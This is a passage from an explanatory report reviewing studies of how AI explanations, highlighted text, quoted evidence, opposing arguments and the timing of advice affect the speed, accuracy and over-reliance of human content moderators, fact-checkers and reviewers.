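The example also shows a weakness in the highlights. "Go back to your country" clearly bears on hate speech, but "lmao" only signals laughter. GPT-4o, not the experts, inferred both phrases when it wrote the explanation, so they are plausible places to look and not a record of what caused the flag. A moderator who treated them as the cause could waste time trying to see what was wrong with "lmao".

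Goyal and colleagues checked 120 explanations by hand and found that all of them accurately reflected the system's record. But an explanation can accurately report a wrong decision. The best version of the system had an F1 score of 0.72 on communities it had not seen in training, so wrong decisions would be fairly common. The researchers did not study how the format affects moderators' trust or decision time, which they name as a limitation.

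For the post about the till, a similar screen could open with "Review: implied accusation of theft", mark the two phrases in the post, and show the full sentence only after a click. It is unclear whether this would be faster than showing the sentence from the start. The full rationales in *BiasX* took hardly longer than a one-word label, so hiding a single sentence might save very little time, though hiding 173 words would save much more.

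### Twenty minutes to under one

The largest reported time saving from highlights and rationales together comes from medical research. A systematic review gathers every study that meets a fixed set of criteria, and people usually have to read whole articles to decide which qualify. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (Mortezaagha and Rahgozar, 2025) describes a system that splits each article into overlapping passages of three to five sentences and highlights those closest to the criteria. GPT-4.1-mini then labels each highlighted passage yes, no or maybe, and adds a confidence score and a short reason. In a pilot with three expert reviewers, the average time per article fell from 20 minutes to under one minute.

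Reviewers must have saved much of that time by not reading the article. At four words a second, a person can read 4,800 words in 20 minutes but only 240 in one minute. The system commented on 636 passages, about 40 per article, so a reviewer who finished in a minute had about a second and a half for each. Reviewers must have skipped most of the highlighted passages as well.

This could be very useful if reviewers still made the right decisions, but the pilot can't establish whether they did. All 16 test articles belonged in the review, so anyone who accepted everything without reading would have scored 100%. The system found all four criteria in only eight of the articles. A reviewer who followed it strictly would have wrongly excluded the other eight, and a systematic review that loses half its studies could reach the wrong conclusion.

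Agreement in the pilot was 91%, but that does not establish accuracy, particularly when everyone sees the same highlighted passages and machine-written reasons. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar acknowledge that explanations may anchor reviewers' judgement, and call for further human studies to measure the net effect. They also did not test highlights or rationales alone, so the pilot can't show which of the two saved the time.

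Ramírez and colleagues tested highlights alone on research abstracts, where there was much less time to save. Without help, screening an abstract took a median of about 13 seconds for one set and 33 seconds for another. Better highlights generally shortened decisions. When all the highlights were good, median accuracy rose from 67% to 78% on the first set and stayed at 67% on the second. Most moderated posts are even shorter than an abstract, so a 95% saving on full articles does not show how much time the same screen would save a moderator.

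### Why preference is not performance

People who compare written explanations and highlighting side by side strongly prefer the written explanations. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 online shoppers six product reviews that an AI had classified as genuine or fake. Each review came with a written explanation from ChatGPT 5.0 and a version with highlighted words. The researchers based the ChatGPT prompt on interviews about how people spot fake reviews. Participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

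| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

"Help with the decision" records whether participants felt that an explanation had helped them decide better. The experiment did not measure whether their decisions improved. It also could not detect the over-reliance that Wang's participants showed, because the AI had classified all six reviews correctly and anyone persuaded by an explanation would have reached the right answer.

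Apart from mental effort, the ratings mostly reflect one overall impression of the written explanation. Satisfaction correlated with ease of understanding at about 0.99, and trust correlated with help with the decision at about 0.96.

Highlighting was also at a disadvantage in this comparison. Genuine and fake reviews use much the same words, so single words reveal little about whether a review is fake, as Naveed and colleagues point out. One reason given in a written explanation was that the reviewer had called the same product a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. Highlighted words can't express that contradiction. Another reason in the same explanation was awkward punctuation, which the highlighted version of the text had removed.

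*BiasX* gives a more direct warning against relying on ratings. About 77% of participants who saw GPT-3.5's rationales agreed that the rationales made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, as did 78% of those who saw expert rationales. But four in ten of GPT-3.5's rationales on subtly toxic posts were wrong, and the expert rationales improved accuracy three times as much.

Naveed's participants saw few advantages in highlighting, and speed was one of them. They had to spend at least two minutes on each review, so a quicker aid could not have saved them any time.

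## Showing evidence or opposing arguments instead of a verdict

A written rationale gives a conclusion and reasons for it, and people often accept a wrong conclusion when the reasons read well. Two other kinds of display leave the conclusion to the reviewer. One shows evidence from outside the item, such as the news story about the Harrowby Wool Fair. The other sets out arguments for and against each possible answer. For the post about the roundabout, one argument might be that "like sheep" demeans the people of Harrowby, and another that the phrase is a common idiom for following a crowd. Neither argument would mention the parade if the model had only the post and the policy.

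Most tests of these displays come from fact-checking, where there are sources to quote.

### Explanations are quicker to read than sources

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each. Other people had used Wikipedia articles to write claims meant to fool readers, and half of the claims were true. One group saw only the claims. A second saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation that ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) wrote from those paragraphs. ChatGPT's answer was right for 78% of the claims.

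| Screen | Accuracy | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Participants took an average of 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.01 minutes with the explanation. The paragraphs totaled about 1,900 words, or nearly eight minutes of reading, so participants must have skipped most of them.

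On average, the explanation helped people as much as the paragraphs did and took 40% of the time. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they weren't telling the two apart.

By these figures, explanations lead to higher accuracy than paragraphs only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. In the example queue, where the model is right 60% of the time, accuracy would be 69.0% with paragraphs and 66.2% with explanations. Each extra correct decision would take 54 minutes of reviewer time, which costs about $16. That is far more than the $1 or $2 of harm per error assumed earlier, so showing paragraphs this long makes sense only where mistakes are expensive.

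Another group saw the paragraphs and the explanation together, and a further group saw two explanations, one for each answer. Both displays reduced over-reliance, but neither made people more accurate than the paragraphs alone. The weakness of paired explanations is that a model defending a false answer must get something wrong, and the reader has to find the mistake. For example, one true claim stated that a single spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. To argue against it, ChatGPT counted proposed missions as visits and treated 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13".

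More recent work also raises concerns about persuasive explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on the AI without improving their accuracy, and persuasive ones caused large swings in decision time. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw only its prediction.

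Access to sources may protect people from a bad explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 online workers checked facts with an AI's help. Explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, according to a summary in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), and participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. People who said they relied less on the AI also used the evidence more, but this correlation does not show that the evidence reduced their reliance, because sceptical people may be more inclined to check.

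### Cutting down the reading

Ten paragraphs may be more than people need. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested showing only three. Participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. The researchers had deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong. Some participants saw the whole article, some saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and some saw an explanation from a language model asked to justify the answer.

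People checked faster with the three paragraphs than with the full article, and their accuracy was comparable. They were also fast with explanations, but missed more of the errors. A short passage works well for checking a simple detail. If the AI has placed a Scottish study in Alberta, one sentence that mentions Scotland is enough to refute it. For complex answers, such as a list of recommended actions, Irons and colleagues suggest that people may still be more accurate with the full article.

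Showing reviewers evidence can save a lot of time when they would otherwise face a long search. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the claims in a research paper against other publications, the paper's derivations and its code. The system's report labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified and links the label to the evidence, but doesn't recommend accepting or rejecting the paper. Ten students with reviewing experience assessed 36 papers. They found an average of 5.6 known problems per paper in 95.6 minutes without the report, and 9.4 in 24.8 minutes with it.

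The comparison somewhat favours the system, because the list of known problems began with claims the system had extracted, although annotators corrected and extended it. The count also covers only genuine problems, so it doesn't measure how many false ones the students passed on. Most of the saving probably came from reducing work that a moderator never does on a twenty-word post, such as tracing a claim through a paper and its code.

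Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a system that marks sentences in a medical record that an AI-written summary has probably left out. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews, which took 11.4 minutes on average without the marks and 11.3 with them. With the marks, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the system had marked rose from 50.4% to 79.0%.

That measure counts sentences the system marked even if the clinician ignored them. The clinicians' own share rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), and they highlighted about half of the omissions that the system marked. On long records, the system had to mark more than 60% of the sentences to meet its safety target, which would leave the clinician with most of the reading.

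### Evidence on the sentences the machine can't settle

Reviewers mostly see items that the machine classifies with low confidence. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ways to help reviewers with such items in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the reference answer.

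The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. It selects word-for-word quotations from the results.
4. It writes a short piece of reasoning about each claim, with a verdict on it.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence.

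They ran this process 50 times per sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors and took the majority verdict as the AI's answer. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that answer. For example, if 24 of 40 usable runs returned "accurate", the confidence was 0.60. This confidence score tracked the AI's accuracy fairly well.

The output came in separate parts, so the researchers could show some and hide others. They recruited ten groups online, averaging 72 people each, and did not require fact-checking skill. One group had no help. Eight saw different selections from the search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The tenth saw a "debate", two full outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts. All raters could search the web themselves, and those who had help also saw repeated warnings that it might be misleading.

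The main results cover the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less. The AI answered 60.5% of them correctly, almost the same rate as in the example queue.

| Help shown | Accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
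| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is estimated from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and far worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so they barely show in the average. Showing a verdict with only a confidence figure also caused significant over-reliance, and the effect of showing a verdict alone was close to significant.

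Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. An AI that gives a wrong verdict may still have found a good quotation and misread it, so a person who sees only the quotation can still reach the right answer. Search results without the selected quotations made little difference, so the AI's choice of what to quote seems to have been the useful part.

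By these figures, the AI would have to be right on more than about 74% of the items for verdicts to lead to higher accuracy than quotations. It is unlikely to be right that often in a review queue of uncertain cases. Where it is, the platform could often leave the items to the machine.

The statistical support for the 6-point gain is moderate. Its *p*-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none had any effect, at least one would produce a *p*-value that low nearly a fifth of the time. The quotations were not significantly better, on average, than most of the other displays. The evidence for over-reliance on the fullest displays is stronger, with *p*-values below 0.001.

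### The extra minutes

Raters took longer with every kind of help, and longest with search results alone, which they may have read carefully because they had no other help. Quotations also added a lot of time, perhaps because raters followed the links to the original pages. Displays with a confidence figure tended to take longer than those without one. The debate contained twice as much text as any other display but did not take the longest, which fits the researchers' suspicion that many raters gave up reading it.

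In a later round, raters given quotations completed 14.8 ratings an hour on sentences of uncertain accuracy. Unaided raters in the first round completed 25.2 an hour, but they worked through the full set, in which most sentences were easier. The quotations therefore probably account for only part of the difference.

If accuracy rises by six percentage points, each extra minute spent per item adds up to about 17 minutes of review time per additional correct decision, or $5 at $18 an hour. For the Harrowby post, a link to a long page of local news would be expensive because of the time needed to read it, whereas a quoted line about residents parading in sheep costumes might take five seconds.

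### Dividing the work by confidence

On all 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual unaided raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among several of them. Having people check every sentence would therefore have made the results worse. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, the unaided majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%.

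Jain and colleagues therefore let the AI judge the sentences where its confidence was above 0.62 and gave the rest to people. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when the raters' majority votes decided the other 280. When the raters had search results and quotations, their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

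Agarwal and colleagues recommended a similar division for true-or-false statements. The DeepMind result indicates that the right kind of help depends on this division. An AI's reasoning may be worth showing across a whole stream of content, where the AI is usually right, but may still do harm in the part sent to people.

The arrangement looks better with majority votes than it would with one reviewer per item. With the individual accuracies in the table, the same calculation gives 88.7% for unaided reviewers and 89.6% with quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Majority votes also take several times as long, since at about five ratings each, people would spend some 20 minutes on every uncertain sentence.

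The results may also be slightly inflated because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, a limitation they acknowledge. Any threshold in a fairly wide range below 0.74 would have given some improvement over the AI alone.

### What practice changed

Practice may also explain the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The unaided votes came from the first round of the study, while the votes with quotations came from a later round that was open to earlier participants. By then, many had practised the task.

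A final round, with an average of 471 people per display, separated the effects of practice and help more clearly. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided raters were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the earlier ten-group comparison. Practice had added more than the quotations had, though some of the increase could also reflect a change in who was still taking part.

Quotations no longer produced a significant benefit. Overall accuracy under the division of labour was 90.3% with unaided majority votes and 90.5% with quotations. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (*p* = 0.004).

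This fits the earlier rule that following advice indiscriminately helps only if the adviser is more accurate than the person. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences in every round. Practised raters exceeded that accuracy by more than new raters did, so its verdicts could improve their accuracy less and reduce it more. They had probably also become better at finding evidence themselves.

In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Those who saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. The bonus did help unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, raising their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. With the bonus on offer, quotations improved overall accuracy by only 3.5 points, which was not a significant gain.

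Professional moderators are probably more like the practised raters than the newcomers. A platform that tests a review tool on new recruits could see a benefit that disappears within months, or could find that showing a verdict does no harm at first but starts to do harm as the team improves.

### One suggested law, or arguments about several

Evidence can settle whether a festival took place, but many moderation decisions depend on how a rule applies. For those decisions, arguments for and against may be more useful. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested such arguments on people who report illegal posts. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users make these reports, which must give reasons. The participants were users at the start of the review process, not moderators.

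The researchers recruited 489 people in Germany and, after exclusions, analysed results from 450. Each participant saw 12 posts, two of them illegal. The illegal posts involved banned symbols, incitement to crime, incitement to hatred or drug sales. Participants had to choose the provision of German law that a post broke, explain their reasons and recommend an action. A third worked without help, another third saw one provision highlighted with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance.

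For each participant who had AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, both designs favoured the same incorrect provision: the single suggestion highlighted it, and the other design gave it stronger supporting arguments than the alternatives. The arguments were therefore unbalanced, and an attentive reader could have guessed which answer the AI favoured.

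| Design | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggested provision | 86.7% | 46.0% | 203.7 s |
| Arguments for and against several | 82.0% | 74.0% | 235.8 s |

People took 32 seconds (16%) longer with the arguments, though the evidence for this delay is borderline (*p* = 0.0498 in a one-tailed test and 0.064 in a regression). The 4.7-point difference in accuracy when the AI was right could easily be chance, but the researchers also could not show that the designs were equally accurate. The 28-point difference when the AI was wrong is much too large to attribute to chance.

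The experiment compared aided and unaided participants only on the quality of their written reasons, which neither kind of AI help improved. It therefore shows which kind makes people more accurate when the AI is wrong, but not whether either is better than no help.

### How often the machine has to be wrong

If the AI errs on a share *e* of posts, the two designs are equally accurate when

86.7 × (1 − *e*) + 46.0 × *e* = 82.0 × (1 − *e*) + 74.0 × *e*

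This gives a break-even error rate of *e* = 4.7 / 32.7, or about 14%. The slower design is more accurate if the AI is wrong more often than about one time in seven. Because of chance variation in the 4.7-point figure alone, the break-even rate could be anywhere from zero to about 32%.

The example queue's 40% error rate is outside that range. At that rate, reviewers would be 70.4% accurate with the single suggestion and 78.8% accurate with the arguments. If the arguments add 32 seconds whether or not the AI is right, each extra correct decision takes a little over six minutes and costs about $1.90. That is much cheaper than with the long Wikipedia passages, and worthwhile if an average error does $2 of harm.

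When reviewer time is fixed, the single suggestion does better. At these speeds, people would make 12.4 correct decisions an hour with it and 12.0 with the arguments. The arguments would lead to more correct decisions per hour only if the AI were wrong more than about 47% of the time. At AI error rates between 14% and 47%, the choice depends on whether the platform is short of reviewer time or can pay for more.

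The kind of mistake matters as much as the number. Sekwenz and colleagues tested three:

- A near miss is a closely related provision, such as incitement to crime for a post that incites hatred.
- An overbroad error is a related provision that stretches the law too far, such as defamation of religion for the same post.
- An out-of-scope error is an irrelevant provision, such as a law on private photographs.

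Combining the published odds ratios with the overall accuracies gives a rough estimate for each type:

| The AI's mistake | Accuracy with one suggestion | Accuracy with arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | About 23% | About 76% |
| Overbroad | About 44% | About 78% |
| Out of scope | About 75% | About 70% |

People rejected most irrelevant suggestions without seeing opposing arguments. The small difference in the last row is well within the estimate's error, though the researchers describe the arguments as having an advantage for all three types. Near misses misled most of the people who saw a single suggestion. If all of an AI's mistakes were near misses, people would be more accurate with opposing arguments than with a single suggestion once the AI erred on about 8% of posts.

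A better model would presumably make fewer absurd mistakes, so near misses would make up a larger share of its remaining errors. A single suggestion might then be wrong less often, but its errors might be harder to catch. Near misses may also do less damage, since a moderator who receives a report under the wrong law can still see that the post is illegal. Classifying posts more accurately did not make participants more restrained. When the AI's error was overbroad, 91.7% of participants shown arguments recommended a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those shown one suggestion, though this difference was not significant.

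### Why opposing arguments helped in one study and not the other

The DeepMind debate and the legal arguments use the same idea, and both seem to have kept people from following wrong answers too readily. But the debate also removed any benefit when the AI was right, whereas people with the legal arguments were right 82.0% of the time in those cases.

The debate's length is one likely reason. It showed two complete sets of searches, quotations, reasoning and verdicts, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. The legal interface gave structured points about each provision, which participants could inspect as they wished. The tasks also differed. A sentence about strawberries and vitamin C is either accurate or inaccurate, so one side of the debate must defend an error. Several laws can plausibly cover the same post, and someone without legal training may not think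 of the right one until they see it in an argument.

Moderators who know their policy well need that reminder less. For the post about the short till, an experienced reviewer already knows that an accusation of theft can be derogatory. Two short arguments could still help the reviewer decide whether "the Harrowby lot" means everyone from the town or a few particular colleagues. But if an earlier post in the thread makes this clear, quoting that post would be quicker than presenting the arguments.

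## Which items to explain, and at what moment

Opposing arguments may be worth an extra half-minute on the post about the short till, but they would waste that time on obvious spam. A team can avoid some of this waste by explaining only the hard items, as *BiasX* suggests for its rationales. The team can also change when an explanation appears, for example by showing it only after the reviewer has given a first answer.

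### The arithmetic of a mixed queue

Suppose 70% of the items in a queue are easy and take 8 seconds each, while 30% are hard and take 20 seconds. Reviewers get 95% of the easy items right and 65% of the hard ones. An aid adds 5 seconds to every item it appears on. It raises accuracy on hard items to 75% but doesn't change accuracy on easy ones.

| When the aid appears | Mean time | Accuracy | Added time per extra correct decision |
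|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 11.6 s | 86.0% | – |
| Always | 16.6 s | 89.0% | 167 s |
| On hard items only | 13.1 s | 89.0% | 50 s |
| On items an imperfect selector picks | 13.0 s | 88.1% | 67 s |

The imperfect selector finds 70% of the hard items and wrongly picks 10% of the easy ones. It shows the aid on 28% of the queue, and three-quarters of those items are hard. At $18 an hour, an extra correct decision costs 83 cents if the aid always appears, 25 cents with perfect selection and 33 cents with the imperfect selector.

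When the selector wrongly picks easy items, each extra correct decision costs more, because reviewers read an aid that can't help them. Missing hard items doesn't change that cost, but it lowers accuracy by 0.9 points. The team could recover those points by showing the aid on every item, which would add 3.6 seconds per item. Each further correct decision would then take 400 seconds of review time, or $2, so this is worthwhile only if the average error does more than $2 of harm.

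Even perfect selection is slower than showing no aid. To bring the average below 11.6 seconds, the team has to save more than 2.1 seconds on each easy item. Showing only the machine's verdict on those items might save about two seconds each, because starting nearer the machine's answer cut decision times by about a quarter in the drift-diffusion example. The average would then be 11.7 seconds, almost the same as without aid, and reviewers would spend 25 seconds on each hard item instead of 20. The risk is that the machine's verdict is wrong on some of the items it rates as easy.

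### Advice before or after a first answer

Swaroop and colleagues tested the timing of advice with logic puzzles. Participants chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Each recommendation came with a short reason. One group saw the advice along with the puzzle. Another group answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third got a random mixture of early advice, late advice and none.

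In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with one that recommended at most 60 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy here includes half credit for choosing an inferior medicine. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that people matched, so it includes some mistakes they would have made anyway.

| Advice | Accuracy, no timer | Mean time | Over-reliance | Accuracy, timer | Mean time | Over-reliance |
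|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86 s | – | 51% | 44 s | – |
| Before the first answer | 77% | 76 s | 41% | 74% | 41 s | 59% |
| After the first answer | 79% | 79 s | 36% | 76% | 55 s | 44% |
| Random mixture | 73% | 76 s | 50% | 73% | 54 s | 44% |

Without a timer, the three groups with advice did not differ significantly on any measure. With the timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than those who answered first and over-relied on the advice more, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. At these speeds, people who saw the advice first would earn credit for about 65 puzzles an hour, compared with 50 for those who answered first.

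Under time pressure, early advice also raised accuracy by 23 points over no advice without adding any time. Moderators will probably gain less, because participants could check the symptom named in the AI's reason against the rules on the screen, while moderators can't check as mechanically whether "like sheep" is demeaning.

The first experiment had 159 participants, who alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the timer. In both kinds of shift, participants were about 17 seconds faster with early advice than with late advice, again with similar accuracy. After working against the timer, they kept much of their faster pace in shifts without it. If a team imposes a tight quota for a busy week, its reviewers might still hurry the week after.

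Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before they accept advice: requiring them to answer first, making them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and showing it only when they clicked a button. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave suggestions with explanations.

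When the AI named the wrong ingredient, 64% of people who were shown its suggestion immediately followed that suggestion, compared with 48% of those who used one of the three designs. In these cases, 8% of the first group and 27% of the second found the right ingredient. Among people with no AI, 49% found it, so the designs undid only part of the harm. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

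Overall accuracy at finding the ingredient was 56% with immediate advice and 57% with the three designs. This implies that the designs lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If the AI were wrong 40% of the time, as in the example queue, and accuracy in each case stayed the same, overall accuracy would be about five points higher with the designs.

The study did not measure decision time, but a 30-second wait on every item would more than triple the average decision time in the invented queue. People also did best on items the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using these designs only for the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision most.

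Giving an answer first doesn't necessarily stop people from changing it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people guessed the answers to questions before they saw what AI systems had answered. The people alone were right on slightly more than a third of the questions, but the human-AI teams were right on 81.7%. Switching to an AI's answer usually corrected a mistake, though it sometimes replaced a correct guess with a wrong one. Moderators who know their policy well are right more often at first, so switching could introduce more errors.

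### Who gains from the delay

In the puzzle experiments, people who over-relied on advice most in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by this tendency and looked at how each group used the random mixture of advice under time pressure. On hard puzzles, the group prone to over-reliance was right 55% of the time with early advice and 70% with late advice. The other group was about equally accurate with either, and faster with early advice.

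These figures come from an exploratory analysis of probably about two dozen people in each group, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. If the gain replicates, a platform could ask for a first answer only from reviewers who tend to follow the machine's mistakes, and only on hard items. It would have to identify those reviewers from their record on items with known answers, because personality questionnaires predicted over-reliance only weakly.

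Another result suggests a risk in giving help selectively. Without a timer, people who got early advice on only some of the puzzles over-relied on it more than people who got it on every puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, and earlier research had also found it. The effect disappeared under time pressure, when people were already over-relying heavily. The calculations for the invented queue assume that an aid works equally well when it is rare, but a reviewer who sees a rationale on only a quarter of items may trust it too much.

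### What extra seconds do

A team can also give people more time on hard items without changing what the screen shows. In the first experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, with an AI's prediction visible from the start. The researchers had reversed some of the AI's correct predictions. People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10% of the time, however long they had.

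A second experiment, with 479 people, used this result to divide a fixed amount of time among items. One group had 25 seconds for each item on which the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds for each of the rest. This did not improve accuracy, which was 61.0%, compared with 61.5% for people who had 17.5 seconds for every item.

Another group had the same division of time and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. On low-confidence items that the AI got wrong, this group was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for the other groups with AI advice. People with no AI were right on 61.8% of those items, so the extra time and the confidence label together recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of the time from that of the label.

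People who had the uneven timing without the label also agreed less often with the AI's confident predictions. The researchers suspect that the long pauses, which came only with doubtful predictions, made the AI look worse than it was. Reviewers may also judge a machine by when its help appears, so it seems wise to tell them what determines the timing.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time before a first answer separately from the time for a final one. People followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision, while the effect of having less time before the first answer depended on the task. This seems to contradict *Deciding Fast and Slow*, where people with more time agreed less with wrong advice. A possible explanation is that people need time to move away from the answer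 they start with. More time would then reduce agreement with the machine when people start with its answer, and increase it when they start with their own.

Deadlines can make people hurry more than necessary. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, then saw an AI's advice and answered again. They normally took about 30 seconds. When they could earn a bonus only by answering correctly within 30 seconds, they took about 20. Accuracy fell slightly, and people who saw highlights or a written explanation became worse at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Without the deadline, written explanations had improved both.

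When people could lose money for a wrong answer, they spent 40% longer on their first answer, but their accuracy barely changed. Unaided people do little better than chance on these reviews, so there was little more they could catch by being careful.

### Finding the hard items

The easiest way to select items is by the machine's own confidence, as Jain and colleagues did, but an item that is hard for the machine may be easy for the reviewer. *Why not both?* (2023) found that people gained most from a model's help when they were unsure and the model was confident. The machine's verdict is therefore most useful on items that only the reviewer is unsure about. When the machine is unsure too, a quotation or opposing arguments would probably help the reviewer more.

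A button that shows an explanation on request lets reviewers get help when they are unsure and adds almost no time to other items. It works only if reviewers know when they need help. Someone who reads "like sheep" as an obvious insult would never press the button, so they wouldn't learn that the comment is about a wool fair.

Disagreement between models is a second signal. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used it to check data that two AI agents had extracted from reports of prostate cancer trials. Both agents ran on the same model, but one saw the whole document, including images of its pages, and the other saw only the text returned by its searches. A person then reviewed the table cells where the agents disagreed, along with a few values that a separate check had failed to confirm.

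| Review | Share of cells reviewed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.7% |
| Random cells | 15.6% | 93.0% |
| Disputed or unconfirmed cells | 15.6% | 95.2% |
| The same, plus cells both agents left empty | 63.4% | 98.0% |

The selected 15.6% of cells held 40% of the errors. About 27% of the selected cells were wrong, compared with roughly 10% of the whole table, so a reviewer found errors more than twice as fast as by random checking. Extending the review to 63.4% of cells added three times as much work as the first step and gained less.

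These accuracy figures hold only if reviewers correct every error they are shown. Real reviewers would miss some, perhaps more often in disputed cells than in randomly chosen ones, because the disputed cells include the more confusing passages.

The same method might catch the Harrowby post. A model given only the post could classify it as an insult, while one that can also search local news could classify it as harmless. Their disagreement would send the post for closer review, and the reviewer would already have the news story. Two models with the same information and similar training would be more likely to make the same mistake.

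A third signal is the length of a model's reasoning. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and may write more on harder cases. Davidson compared the length of this text from six models with people's response times in the experiment on pairs of hate-speech posts. The correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the decisions by the combination of slurs in the two posts.

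The correlation for single decisions is weak partly because people's response times are noisy. Davidson estimates that even a predictor capturing the main effects of all the features varied in the experiment would reach a correlation of only about 0.26. Still, a team would do better to use reasoning length to find types of case that need an aid than to apply a cut-off to each post. For instance, it might learn that posts with reclaimed slurs deserve more review time.

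Models also agreed with people less often when they reasoned longer. On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned most, it made the same choice as the participant 51% to 63% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 75% to 95% on the fifth where it reasoned least. These figures don't establish that the models made more mistakes on the pairs they reasoned about most, because no pair had a correct answer and two people might also disagree on the difficult ones.

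### Rules written by moderators

Moderators can also do some of the selecting before any post reaches them. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Lai, Carton and colleagues asked 240 online workers to act as moderators and write at least ten keyword rules for when to trust a toxicity model. The system reports a comment if it contains a rule's keyword and the model classifies it as toxic. The researchers compared this with a simpler method used on Reddit, which reports every comment that contains a chosen word.

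Participants could search for a word and see how the model classified the comments that contained it. On Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, their rules gave higher precision (the share of reported comments that were toxic) than the model alone or simple keyword reports. Even "you" was a useful rule on these comments, because the model was good at distinguishing personal attacks from other uses of the word.

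On Reddit comments, which differed from the training data, the rules still improved on the model but did no better than simple keyword reports. A list of the words that most influenced the model helped people write rules faster. It also led some to choose words that were poor predictors on Reddit, so the combined precision of the rules on Reddit was lower than when people saw only the model's classifications.

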